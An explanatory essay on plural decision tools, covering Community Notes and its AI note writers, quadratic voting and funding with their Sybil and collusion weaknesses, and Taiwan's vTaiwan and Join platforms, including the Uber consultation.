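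AI systems can now write notes too. Developers enrol an AI note writer, which finds eligible posts and proposes notes using the tools described in X's *community notes* documentation. Human contributors still rate these notes, and the same scoring determines whether they appear. In February 2026, X began testing "Collaborative Notes", in which its Grok model drafts a note on request and contributors improve it through ratings and suggestions, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*.

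### What the notes achieve

Chuai and colleagues followed 437,396 Community Notes, with 35 million ratings, from November 2022 to July 2024. X displayed only 10% of them, and 30% of those later disappeared, so about 7% appeared and stayed up. Notes about health and politics, and notes on posts by influential users, were among the most likely to disappear.

Many unseen notes should not be shown, but the low share of notes shown also reflects a shortage of raters and the difficulty of getting opposed sides to agree. Truong and colleagues cite research which found that, for 74% of misleading posts with an accurate note, the note was never shown to users.

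The notes that do appear often come late. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) puts the average delay at 15 hours, by which time a post has typically reached 80% of its audience. Even if a note then halved the remaining views, it would cut the total by only 10%.

Delay may help explain why the evidence on whether notes reduce sharing looks contradictory. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) points out that one team first found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61% on average, and later found no effect on engagement. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that posts get about 50% fewer reposts if the note arrives within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer if it takes 48 hours. A fast note therefore probably reduces sharing much more than the average note does.

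Users corrected by a note also don't seem to post misleading content less often afterwards, according to *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026).

AI has made writing notes much easier. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers nearly 424,000 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. AI accounts wrote 7.4% of them over the whole period and 12.7% in the last month. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. On political topics, the rates were 15.8% and 5.7%. Some of this difference may come from the posts the AI accounts choose, since they can only annotate posts they classify as misleading. Human raters stop some of the AI accounts' mistakes. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that raters kept a note that called Donald Trump a "private citizen" from appearing.

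But people still have to rate all these notes. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the number of submitted notes rose by 59% while ratings per note fell by 35%, according to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026). These figures imply that total ratings rose by only about 3%. X could also let AI rate notes, but a displayed note would then no longer show that people who usually disagree had accepted it.

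*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) examines whether Community Notes improved after it switched from majority rule to bridging. It compares the eight months before the switch with the seven months after. Ten people judged 160 notes without relying on X's ratings. The later notes scored higher on average (28.8 against 15.5), but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The new rule gave a verdict on fewer notes.

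The clearer change was that contributors split less neatly into two opposing camps, with a measure of that split falling from 0.74 to 0.65. However, the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%. The pattern held among people who were active in both periods, which makes it less likely that newcomers caused it. Still, the whole platform switched at once, so Bertani and colleagues had no comparison group and cannot rule out other causes.

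### Conformity and sabotage

Since September 2022, X has also judged contributors by whether their ratings match a note's final verdict. Newcomers must match it often enough before they can write notes. This keeps out careless and hostile raters, but it also gives everyone a reason to guess how others will rate.

Alimohammadi and colleagues found signs of such guessing. After X introduced the rule, the share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained there moved toward the centre. Among 1,202 people who were active before and after, the correlation between shared viewpoint and rating fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Posts on controversial topics began to receive fewer notes than other posts.

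Bertani and colleagues saw a similar move toward the centre after the earlier change and interpreted it as a decline in polarisation. Neither team can tell from ratings alone whether raters have become fairer or have learned to copy the majority. The difference matters because agreement between opponents is informative only if they reach it independently, and because the first people to notice a new danger may well be in a minority. Alimohammadi and colleagues suggest giving more weight to raters whose judgments are consistent over time, even when they regularly dissent.

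Bridging makes it hard for one side to get a note published on its own, but it also makes notes easy to block. Truong and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated raters and notes, so they knew which notes were helpful. When every rater rated every note, the algorithm missed only 1.3% of the helpful ones. With a more realistic pattern of ratings, it missed over 40% in every scenario, even though all the raters were honest. Once about 12% of raters consistently marked down notes they considered helpful, no helpful notes got through. X's filter for unreliable raters stopped working at the same point, because it compares raters with the consensus, which the dishonest raters had by then shifted.

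The exact figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, but people do try this. One Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful, and the note lost its helpful status after about a day. The Columbia Journalism Review reports at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and another.

A note can disappear without an organised campaign. Chuai and colleagues found that ratings surge once a note becomes visible. People who share the writer's outlook tend to rate it up, and their opponents rate it down. X's waiting period is partly a response to this, and the model that sets its length now checks for sudden bursts of ratings. Polis is also open to sabotage, especially by anyone who can create many fake accounts.

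### Bridging in the feed

In *Prosocial Media*, Weyl, Tang and their co-authors propose extending bridging from corrections to the whole feed. Platforms would label each post with the communities whose internal divisions it bridges. Communities and individuals could pay subscriptions to give such posts more weight, so platforms would depend less on advertising. In *AI Referees Can Help*, Tang (2026) also recommends public AI referees to shift online debates from whose side someone is on to what is actually happening.

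Nobody has tested the full design, but researchers have tried parts of it. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) recruited 9,386 people in the United States to install a browser extension that changed their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a control group or one of five new ranking methods. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election.

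Together, the five methods reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. On a scale of 0 to 100, the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other shrank by 1.5 points. This is small, but it would reverse two and a half years of the rise in American polarisation, which has been about 0.6 points a year. Trust in other people also rose slightly. Support for political violence, empathy with the other side and knowledge of the news did not change measurably, and people reported slightly worse experiences online.

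Earlier experiments with Facebook and Instagram feeds found no effect on polarisation, but Stray and colleagues cite one on X that reduced it by 2.1 points. In that experiment, a browser extension moved hostile political posts down the feed for ten days. A permanent change could have a larger effect, since the extension did not work on phones and gave people no reason to change what they posted.

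The experiment is better evidence for changing feeds than for bridging. Only two methods had a clear effect on their own. One added news from reliable and politically varied sources, and the other promoted posts with a compassionate or thoughtful tone and demoted insults and outrage. The second method has "bridging" in its name, but it scored posts on how they were written rather than on who agreed with them.

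"Diverse Approval", the method closest to bridging in Tang and Weyl's sense, replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both the average Republican and the average Democrat would find valuable. Its estimated effect was in the right direction but could have been due to chance. It was also the only one of the five methods that reduced the time people spent on X, which gives a company that sells advertising a reason not to adopt it.

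## How do quadratic voting and quadratic funding work?

Quadratic voting, which Weyl invented, and quadratic funding, which grew out of it, try to measure how strongly people feel as well as what they approve of. Polis and Community Notes record who approves of a statement but not how much they care, so a person who would lose their livelihood and a person with a passing opinion each get one click.

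### Paying for votes

In quadratic voting, everyone gets the same number of credits to spend across several issues, and casting v votes on one issue costs v² credits. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4, three cost 9 and four cost 16. The second vote therefore costs 3 credits, the third 5 and the fourth 7.

In quadratic voting, v votes on an issue cost v² credits. If each vote is worth u credits to a voter, given what she would gain by winning and the chance that her vote decides the result, she maximises uv − v² by buying v = u/2 votes. Someone who cares three times as much therefore buys three times as many votes. According to The Big Questions' *Quadratic Voting* (2018), essentially no other pricing rule has this property. If every vote cost the same, anyone who valued votes above that price would spend all their credits on one issue. If v votes cost v³ credits, someone who cared four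 times as much would buy only twice as many votes.

If 60 people mildly oppose a plan and buy one vote each, while 40 people badly want it and buy three each, the plan wins by 120 to 60, although it would lose an ordinary vote. In a conversation with Tang, which Tang's government office, PDIS, published as *2018 11 21 meeting with glen weyl* (2018), Weyl described this as a way for minorities to protect themselves without relying on judges or officials.

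Quadratic voting can also protect the wrong minority. If 20 suppliers of synthetic DNA cast nine votes each against a screening rule and 100 other people cast one each in favour, the rule loses 180 to 100. The suppliers can outvote the others because they know exactly what screening would cost them, while few people feel strongly about an unlikely catastrophe.

The argument for quadratic voting assumes that each person has one account and acts alone, and that an extra vote from anyone is equally likely to change the result. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) proves that the last assumption is not quite true when voters behave strategically, but that the outcome still approaches the best one as the number of voters grows.

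Their proof concerns votes that people buy with money. Weyl prefers to give everyone an equal budget of credits, which stops the rich from buying more influence. But credits reveal less than money, because they show only which issues matter most to each person. Someone who cares intensely about every issue will spend their credits in the same way as someone who cares only slightly about them all.

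### Paying for public goods

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, apply similar mathematics to donations. Under quadratic funding, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions:

funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

A government or donor pays the difference between this amount and what people gave.

| Contributions | Sum of square roots | Project receives | Subsidy |
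| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 people give $1 each | 100 | $10,000 | $9,900 |
| One person gives $100 | 10 | $100 | $0 |
| One person gives $1 from each of 100 false accounts | 100 | $10,000 | $9,900 |

The subsidy counteracts free-riding. With ordinary donations, a person who gives a dollar adds a dollar to the project but enjoys only a small part of the benefit. Under quadratic funding, if 100 people have each given $1, a small increase in one person's gift raises the project's funding by about 100 times as much. Each person keeps giving until the value to them of another dollar of funding, in dollars, falls to the square root of their gift divided by the sum of the square roots of everyone's gifts. These fractions add up to 1, so at that point another dollar of funding is worth exactly a dollar to everyone combined, and further funding would cost more than it was worth.

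The proof assumes that donors are selfish and act independently, and that the organiser can tell them apart. Quadratic funding also needs a large subsidy. In the first row of the table, contributors supply only 1% of the money, so quadratic funding can help a society decide which vaccine research to support but cannot make anyone pay for that research.

For limited budgets, Buterin and his co-authors suggest mixing the formula with ordinary donations. If the formula gets a weight of one tenth, the 100 people who give $1 each raise $1,090 for their project. This mix underfunds large projects, which stop growing while another dollar would still produce roughly $10 of benefit.

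### False accounts and real friends

The last row of the table shows a Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many people to gain their combined influence. This also works in quadratic voting, where one account with 100 credits can cast 10 votes on an issue, but 100 accounts with one credit each can cast 100 in total. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) gives the general rule that splitting a budget over n accounts multiplies voting power by √n. Both methods therefore need a way to check that each account belongs to a different person.

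Identity checks do not prevent collusion between real people, which *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) describes as the most concerning disadvantage of quadratic voting. Suppose two voters have 100 credits each and favour different projects. Acting alone, each can give their favourite 10 votes. If both split their credits equally between the two projects, each project gets about 7.07 votes from each voter, or 14.1 in total. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) identifies this gain, a factor of √2, as the largest such a pair can achieve.

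Collusion is more profitable in quadratic funding. If two friends each give $1,000 to a sham project, it receives $4,000 and they can split a $2,000 profit. If they each give $1 million, the profit is $2 million. Buterin's review *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell* warns that even two colluders can extract an unlimited amount, although in practice the subsidy pool limits how much they can take.

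### Discounting people who agree

In the *⿻ Voting* chapter of *Plurality*, Tang and Weyl go further and conclude that voting rules should discount votes according to how closely the voters are connected. This would weaken collusion and also change how ordinary groups of like-minded people count. Their reasoning builds on work by the statistician Lionel Penrose. If 10,000 people vote by tossing coins, most of their votes cancel out, and one side typically leads by only about 100, the square root of 10,000. A bloc of 100 people who always vote together can match that lead. In the simplest version of the discount, a perfectly united bloc of 10,000 would count as 100.

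This reasoning depends heavily on treating independent votes like coin tosses. If 10,000 people study the same evidence separately and most reach the same conclusion, their votes do not cancel out, and their agreement is a good reason to believe them. A discount is fair only if there is a way to tell these people from a bloc that follows a leader.

Buterin's "pairwise" scheme uses the votes themselves to detect blocs. It gives each pair of voters one vote and splits it among the issues on which the two agree. *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell* illustrates the scheme with three like-minded voters (Alice, Bob and Charlie) who support a proposal, C, and two voters (David and Eve) who oppose it and agree on nothing else. The votes below fit Buterin's description.

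| | Issue A | Issue B | Issue C | Issue D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bob | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Charlie | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| David | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Eve | No | Yes | No | No |

Alice and Bob agree on four issues, so their pair gives C a quarter of a vote. Charlie agrees with each of them on three, so those two pairs give C a third of a vote each. The total in favour is 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 11/12. David and Eve agree only on C, so their pair casts a whole vote against it. C fails by 1 to 11/12, though it would win an ordinary vote by three to two.

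Buterin likes this design because a hundred accounts with one owner would probably all vote the same way, so each pair would have very little weight. But the vote in the example is easy to manipulate. If Charlie switches to No on issue A, he agrees with Alice and with Bob on only two issues. His pairs with Alice and Bob then each give issue C half a vote, and it passes with 1¼. Issue A still passes too, so he loses nothing by voting falsely. Buterin acknowledges that the scheme is imperfect. In the funding version, the amount an attacker can take still grows with the square of the number of accounts, and finding a better rule is an open research problem.

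### Gitcoin

Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software and other public goods, has the longest record with quadratic funding. Each round has a fixed subsidy pool, usually between $50,000 and $200,000, and Gitcoin scales the subsidies to fit it. The fixed pool limits how much money can be lost to fraud, but any group that gets more than its share leaves less for other projects.

*Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (Pasquini, 2020) found in early data from the platform that people spread small donations over many projects and quickly exhausted the matching pools. Projects also backed one another to a significant extent, which could be collusion or programmers supporting software they use.

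Even when nobody cheats, quadratic funding gives too much to a project if donors also care about one another's benefit, as Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) prove in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*. Six of the eight volunteer round managers they interviewed complained that it favoured the most popular projects, and several called it a "popularity contest". One said donors lacked the time to read every description and chose names they remembered.

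Their alternative rewards agreement between groups. For each pair of groups, it adds up each group's contributions, leaving out people who belong to both, then multiplies the two sums and takes the square root. The subsidy is twice the total of these square roots, scaled to fit the pool. Suppose 100 people give $1 each and each belongs to a single group. If they all belong to the same group, the project gets no subsidy. Before scaling, two groups of 50 would earn it $100, ten groups of ten would earn $900, and 100 groups of one would earn the original $9,900. Gitcoin knew little about its donors, so it treated everyone who gave to the same project as a group.

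Between late 2023 and the 2025 paper, Gitcoin hosted 38 rounds and distributed about $4.5 million. In 32 of them, the managers chose the new rule or a mix of the new and old rules. All eight interviewees thought the new rule distributed money better, though the sample was small and the interviewers had designed the rule. Half of the interviewees worried that it would reduce participation, because a small gift no longer guaranteed a large subsidy and campaigning for donors was less rewarding.

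### Colorado's legislature

Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting in 2019 to prioritise spending bills. They had about $40 million for more than 100 bills that would cost over $120 million, according to The Colorado Sun (2019). The year before, each member had voted for 15 bills, which produced what Representative Chris Hansen called a "big blob" of bills with similar vote totals. Quadratic voting gave a clear order, with a bill on equal pay for women at the top.

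Some members had to remind themselves what a square was, but software did most of the arithmetic, so it was not a serious obstacle. It is less clear that they needed quadratic voting. Democrats in the state Senate ranked the bills instead, and the senator in charge thought this was a more straightforward way to reach a similar result.

Colorado's 2019 results suggest that legislators voted strategically, although Tang said in an interview on archive.tw that the state used quadratic voting to prevent this. Bills on sports betting and tax refunds, two of the session's most significant proposals, got few votes, and Hansen thought his colleagues were saving their credits because those bills would get money anyway. The theory predicts this, since the value of a vote depends on its chance of changing the result. A low score may therefore mean either that an issue is unimportant or that everyone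 expects somebody else to deal with it, an ambiguity that is dangerous when the issue is a disaster.

The polls were advisory, and party leaders sometimes overrode them. Senate Republicans joined in 2022, and state agencies also adopted the method. In *Quadratic Voting in Colorado*, RadicalxChange, the nonprofit that supplied the software, describes a task force that used the method to compare 19 proposals and found strong support for a new behavioural health agency, which the governor endorsed.

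In January 2024, Denver District Court's *Order re: Determination of Questions of Law* stopped the legislature's anonymous polls, ruling that they were secret ballots and broke the state's open meetings law. The judge called quadratic voting useful and lawful, provided that the public could see how each legislator voted. But publishing the votes makes it harder for members to resist pressure from party leaders and easier for them to collude, since they can check whether a partner in a vote trade kept the bargain. Goodland reported in *The votes are in and here’s what Colorado lawmakers want to spend* that Democrats in both chambers replaced the method that spring.

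### Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon

Taiwan has let the public use quadratic voting since 2019, in a government competition for projects that improve public services. Each voter gets 99 points, enough for up to nine votes on one project. Tang introduced the method in *You make a wish, the whole people are ”willing to”* and predicted that the winner would be "the most eagerly anticipated one".

Few of Taiwan's roughly 23 million people take part in the Presidential Hackathon's quadratic vote. Presidential Hackathon's *民眾平方投票結果 公告* reports 10,713 participants in 2020, of whom 9,536 voted. Its *2022總統盃黑客松 民眾平方投票結果* (2022) reports 5,400 participants in 2022. There were 7,267 in 2024, but voting lasted twelve days that year and only six in 2022, so the increase does not necessarily mean that interest grew.

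Strength of feeling changed the order of the projects. In Presidential Hackathon's *2024民眾平方投票 公告版F* (2024), a proposal about defibrillators on buses got 458 votes from 65 people, while one to help young farmers got 397 votes from 102.

The same results do not show why some voters felt so strongly. One team received 3,477 votes from 437 people, or about eight each. Eight votes use 64 of a voter's 99 points, so most of these people almost certainly didn't spread their points widely. They may have thought the project unusually good, or the team may have asked its friends and colleagues to vote. Identity checks, which the competition still required in September 2026, cannot distinguish between these explanations. A correlation discount might reduce the team's score, but it would do so whichever explanation was true.

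### Does the discount break political equality?

Quadratic voting gives everyone the same budget and the same prices for votes. A correlation discount is harder to reconcile with political equality because it makes a person's vote count for less when others vote the same way. In Buterin's example, three people lose to two because the three also agree about other things.

Tang and Weyl reply that equal votes can produce very unequal power. If the same majority wins every time, the minority's votes never change anything. In their view, discounting existing alliances encourages new ones that cut across old divisions, so the same people do not always lose. Buterin adds that democracies already depart from equal weights. The United States Senate gives every state two seats whatever its population, partly on the theory that ten million voters in one state are more alike than ten million spread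 over ten states.

The reply works better as an argument against permanent majorities than as a defence of minorities in general. A minority that votes together because others mistreat it is also a bloc, so the discount would remove some of the protection quadratic voting gives it. The Senate is also an imperfect precedent, because its weights are fixed and public, whereas under a correlation discount nobody knows how much their vote will count until everyone else has voted.

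One of the Gitcoin managers Miller and colleagues interviewed had seen a related problem. Donors who had watched the same projects deliver round after round, and independently reached the same conclusion about them, lost influence because they agreed. Virologists who all want to stop a dangerous experiment could lose influence in the same way, since their shared training would probably make them agree on many other questions too. At Gitcoin, a mistaken discount reduces a project's subsidy, and the managers can return to the old formula in the next round. In a binding public vote, it would reduce a citizen's voting power, so the case for discounts is much stronger for grants and advisory polls than for elections.

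## What did vTaiwan and Join change in Taiwan?

Plurality has had its longest trial in national politics in Taiwan. The two main instruments are vTaiwan, a process in which volunteers and officials consult the public about digital law, and Join, the government's website for petitions and consultations. Both grew out of the work of a group of programmers who began by rebuilding bad government websites.

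### Forking the government

In October 2012, Taiwan's government launched a website showing the actual sale prices of homes, but it crashed constantly. Four programmers used the same data to build their own site, and it became very popular. The Ministry of the Interior then redesigned the official site so that the programmers could no longer retrieve the data, as Ming-sho Ho recounts in a 2022 case study for the European Democracy Hub.

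The episode helped create g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community of volunteers who build better versions of government services. Their web addresses copied the official ones with a zero in place of the "o", so people could reach the volunteers' version by changing one character. Some ministers merged the improvements into official services, according to Plurality's *The Life of a Digital Democracy*. This is the "fork and merge" approach that Buterin contrasts with libertarian exit.

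One of g0v's first projects turned the national budget into interactive charts. Taipei's city government later worked with g0v volunteers on a similar site, and the national government followed after 2016. In another project, more than 500 people checked the education ministry's dictionary and found over 4,000 faulty entries. Volunteers also typed in 300,000 records of political donations that the state had released only on paper. A change in the law let citizens see such records digitally in 2018.

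Forking works for services because two websites can run side by side until one proves better. Volunteers can't run a rival law, so they need a way to take part in government decisions. *Strong or thin digital democracy? (2024)* argues that Taiwan's open data policy in the 2010s never gave citizens or civil society groups an established part in those decisions.

The route opened after students and other activists occupied parliament in March 2014 to stop the government from pushing through a trade agreement with China. The occupation, known as the Sunflower movement, lasted about three weeks. Volunteers from g0v ran its communications and live streams, and half a million people demonstrated in support. The speaker of parliament eventually accepted the activists' demand for a review process before any vote on the agreement.

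Jaclyn Tsai, a minister in the government that the protesters had opposed, then went to a g0v hackathon and asked for a tool to help officials and citizens talk to each other. The volunteers built vTaiwan. Tang, a g0v programmer who had helped run the occupation's network, worked on it at Tsai's invitation. After a change of government, Tang replaced Tsai in the cabinet in October 2016.

### The Uber case

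Uber began operating in Taipei in 2013, and taxi drivers soon protested that its drivers and cars lacked the proper licences. vTaiwan took up the dispute in 2015. The four stages of its process are proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation.

In the proposal stage, facilitators limited the question to people without a professional licence who drive passengers for money, and avoided larger arguments about Uber or the sharing economy, as Tang explained in a talk on archive.tw.

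The opinion stage was a four-week poll on Polis. It had 3,000 participants according to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*, and more than 4,500 according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. Participants soon split into two camps, with about twice as many people against Uber as for it. Because Polis shows which statements both camps accept, participants began to write statements that might win over the other side. One such statement was that ordinary taxis should adopt a five-star rating system like Uber's. According to archive.tw, Tang recalled that even Uber agreed.

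The poll ended with seven statements that nearly everyone supported. MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) quotes three of them:

- The government should set up a fair regulatory regime.
- Private passenger vehicles should be registered.
- Drivers should be free to join several fleets and platforms.

The first is so vague that each camp could read its own policy into it. The other two would change something.

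For the reflection stage, the parties met in public for two hours on 27 August 2015, with the poll's results as their agenda. Facilitators put the shared demands to each party and marked its answers on a whiteboard. According to Tang's account on archive.tw, Uber promised to show the government its insurance terms. A taxi fleet offered to launch a new class of taxi to compete with Uber if the government relaxed pricing rules, and the transport minister agreed to relax them. The independent drivers' association still objected to Uber's 20% cut of each fare.

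The legislation stage produced rules for "multi-purpose taxis", which passengers can book through an app. Many accounts of the case end with these rules and present the dispute as resolved.

### The dispute comes back

Uber kept using private cars. A legislator from the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) admitted to Fortune (2017) that taxi associations had lobbied heavily for a ban. In November 2016, the authorities said they would ask Apple and Google to remove Uber's apps from their stores. Uber published an open letter urging the president to let the people decide. According to FPRI's *Uber's Taiwan Trauma* (2017), the transport ministry believed Uber was refusing to admit what kind of business it was, or to follow the rules and pay the taxes that applied to it.

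In January 2017, Taiwan sharply raised the penalties for unlicensed services. Officials imposed more than NT$1 billion in fines (over US$30 million) within a month, and Uber ended its private-car service on 10 February. The Control Yuan, the state's watchdog, later doubted that the fines had done much to improve the taxi trade's management or competitiveness. By then, Uber had returned with drivers who worked through car rental companies, an arrangement some suspected was a sham.

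In 2019, the ministry closed that route too by amending Article 103-1 of the transport regulations. Rental cars now had to charge by the hour or day, which made them useless for short trips. Amit Jain of Uber raised the plan with Tang that April, in a meeting transcribed on archive.tw (2019), and Tang replied that most rental drivers would need another licence. Later that month, about 5,000 Uber drivers protested in Taipei. Hochen Tan, a former transport minister, wrote in the Taipei Times that the amendment's unstated purpose was to exclude Uber and protect the taxi fleets.

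After the ministry announced the final rule in June, Uber complained that officials had not responded to its calls for open dialogue. It also publicised a survey in which 77% of respondents opposed the rule. When the ministry gave Uber drivers more time to qualify, hundreds of taxis drove slowly around the cabinet building in protest (Shan, 2019, *Hundreds of taxis join protest extension for Uber drivers*).

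Enforcement began that December. A drivers' alliance estimated that 7,000 to 8,000 of Taiwan's 12,000 Uber drivers had taxi certificates by then, but only 2,000 to 3,000 had taxi plates, according to the Taipei Times. Uber now operates legally as a taxi company, and Tang has credited the multi-purpose taxi rules with making this possible.

The 2015 consultation pointed toward the eventual solution, in which Uber works with registered cars and licensed drivers. But getting there took four more years, protests by both sides and enormous fines. vTaiwan helped people agree on principles but did little to make anyone follow them. The transport ministry was able to enforce them because Uber is a visible company with money to lose, whereas a secretive group with a dangerous virus would be much harder to fine.

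### Where the 80% comes from

vTaiwan's reputation rests heavily on one statistic, which is that it handled 26 issues and that 80% of them led to government action. The earliest traceable version is in g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page* (2018), a draft that volunteers wrote in March of that year. They reported that people had discussed 26 cases through vTaiwan by the end of February and that 80% had led to "some decisive government action".

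That would be about 21 cases. The volunteers did not list them or explain what counted as decisive, but they described three "accomplishments":

- Parliament passed an act creating a financial technology "sandbox", in which companies can test services that the law doesn't yet cover.
- The administration pledged to turn the points of agreement on Uber into a regulation.
- vTaiwan held an online discussion about intimate images shared without consent. The volunteers mentioned no government action on this at all.

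Claims about vTaiwan's effect on legislation became stronger as people repeated them. In *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, Beth Noveck, who directs a research centre on governance at New York University, credits vTaiwan with "26 pieces of national legislation". Tang and Weyl write in their book that 80% of 28 issues led to "legislative action". But in a 2020 interview on archive.tw, Noveck's colleague Dane Gambrell asked Tang whether the figure of 26 was still right. Tang answered that a few had since moved from draft to law, which means some of the 26 had been only drafts.

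One of vTaiwan's most famous successes produced a bill that never became law. Taiwan's finance ministry had spent years trying to legalise online alcohol sales, while merchants and groups worried about children's access failed to address each other's concerns. In March 2016, about 450 people discussed the question on vTaiwan. Within weeks they had recommended that only a few platforms sell alcohol and that buyers pay by credit card and collect their orders from convenience stores. The government put these recommendations into a bill by late April. The new administration then took office and withdrew all pending bills, and this one never returned. Ho's case study still lists online alcohol sales among the disputes that vTaiwan solved. It may be one of the 21 cases counted as leading to decisive action, if sending a bill to parliament qualifies.

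The number of participants is doubtful too. MIT Technology Review reported in 2018 that 200,000 people had taken part in a vTaiwan discussion. That would average almost 7,700 people for each of the 26 cases, far more than the Uber poll attracted. The figure is more likely to be the size of vTaiwan's mailing list, which People Powered's *vTaiwan's hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* puts at 200,000 in 2020.

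By early 2018, vTaiwan had held consultations on 26 issues, and its volunteers believed that most had influenced the government. At least one consultation contributed to an important law, but nobody has published a list that would let outsiders check the influence of the rest.

### A tiger without teeth

Ministries had no legal duty to follow vTaiwan's recommendations, or even to respond to them, and the government could refuse to discuss a subject there. Jason Hsu, a former activist who helped create vTaiwan and later sat in parliament for the opposition, called it "a tiger without teeth".

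Tang has nevertheless described the process as binding. In the 2020 interview, Tang explained that it worked as long as some minister was willing to summon the relevant officials from across the government. Political pressure also helped, as members of parliament pressed the premier to keep vTaiwan going in the five months between the 2016 change of government and Tang's appointment. A digital communications bill would have obliged the cabinet to respond to such consultations, but it did not pass. Tang attributed this to a technicality, which was that the bill gave the duty to the whole cabinet although the president had by then promised a separate digital ministry. That ministry opened under Tang in 2022, but two years later Tang and Weyl's book still listed the lack of any duty to respond among vTaiwan's problems.

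By then vTaiwan had faded. Hsu says that nobody has used it for a major decision since 2018 and that legislators don't take it seriously. Tang and Weyl partly blame the pandemic, which interrupted the weekly meetings, but by Hsu's account the decline began well before that. They also say that the process demanded a lot of unpaid work and covered a narrow range of subjects, and these explanations fit better. The new administration had limited it to the digital economy. In 2018, Karen Yu, a legislator from the ruling party, said that vTaiwan was "not a huge priority" and had at times come "close to death".

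Tang takes a more favourable view, in which vTaiwan was a laboratory and the government adopted what worked. Ministries appointed "participation officers", civil servants who run similar meetings, and these had handled 60 cases by January 2020, more than twice as many as vTaiwan. One began with a citizen's petition that called the tax-filing software "user-hostile". The officers brought critics and officials together in workshops to redesign it, as RadicalxChange's *The Missing Half of Open Government* describes. This did carry vTaiwan's process into government, but it put civil servants in charge instead of independent volunteers.

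The volunteers continue without direct government support. People Powered reports that five to seven active contributors now organise events for about 50 people each, most of them well educated and aged between 20 and 40. Taiwan's human rights commission used some of the volunteers' feedback in its advice on a draft AI law, but the volunteers have no figures on how many policies they have shaped. When they wanted a response to their discussion of a new law against fraud, they filed a petition on Join.

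### What Join's petitions achieve

The government launched Join in 2015. Unlike vTaiwan, it requires agencies to reply. If a petition gets 5,000 signatures within 60 days, the responsible agency must answer it publicly within two months, according to the Taipei Times (2017). This duty comes from the platform's official guidelines, and an agency can reject the petition if it explains why.

The threshold is about one signature for every 4,700 people in Taiwan. Bertelsmann Stiftung considers this low, noting that the equivalent site in much smaller Latvia requires 10,000 signatures. Even so, only 289 of the 13,853 proposals made by June 2022 reached it, or about 2%. Tang has estimated on archive.tw that half of the successful petitions led to a change in a law or regulation, which would be about one proposal in a hundred. Tang also said that the share of successful petitions leading to a change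 could hardly be much higher, because people on both sides of an argument sometimes petition. In 2017, over 8,000 people asked for Taiwan to move to Japan's time zone, and a similar number asked for it to keep its own.

Some petitions had clear results. Taiwan used to restrict menstrual cups so tightly that nobody could sell them online. A group of businesswomen gathered 6,100 signatures in two weeks, compared the rules with those of other countries, and won approval in March 2017.

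Independent researchers have found a mixed record. In *The Determinants of E-petitions on Government Responsiveness* (2019), Kun-yi Chen examined the 156 petitions that agencies had answered by the end of 2018. Most agencies missed the deadline, and they generally did less when a petition required changing the law. Petitions did better when they drew on more varied sources and attracted more attention. Over time, the replies became slower but more substantial.

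In a later study, *When does digital democracy work?*, Terrence Chen analysed 262 petitions and interviewed officials and citizens to find out in which policy areas petitioners succeed. They were more likely to succeed in "open" areas, where new issues keep arising, and in "collaborative" ones, where the main interest groups share the government's aims. They were unlikely to succeed in "adversarial" areas, where the government is in conflict with social groups, or in "technocratic" ones, where experts dominate the decisions.

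Join reaches far more people than vTaiwan did, and its users are older and less technically minded than vTaiwan's. Tang and Weyl say that roughly half the population has used Join, although most may have only visited or signed something. Signing a petition involves little discussion, so Join has sometimes added Polis. In one such case in 2018, a proposal to cane drunk drivers and sex offenders divided people into three camps, including one that thought caning too lenient. The statements they agreed on were about prevention, and the government began to consider ideas such as alcohol locks for cars.

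### Do these tools reduce partisan conflict?

Tang and Weyl offer Taiwan's low polarisation as evidence for its digital democracy, citing research that consistently puts it among the five countries where people feel least hostile toward political opponents. They don't claim to have shown that the digital tools caused this. Some studies they cite would make such a claim harder to support, because they found that political polarisation has risen slightly since the Sunflower movement, the period in which Taiwan adopted the tools. Low hostility may equally explain why the tools worked as well as they did.

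Taiwan mostly handled its most bitter disputes outside vTaiwan and Join. Chia-liang Kao, one of g0v's founders, wanted the government to use vTaiwan for pension and labour reform, but it didn't. The compromise on same-sex marriage was very much in the spirit of bridging, but judges and politicians reached it without Polis. The Constitutional Court required a law within two years, and a proposal for same-sex marriage failed in a referendum. The government then wrote a bill that addressed one of the opponents' main fears by marrying the couple without legally joining their families.

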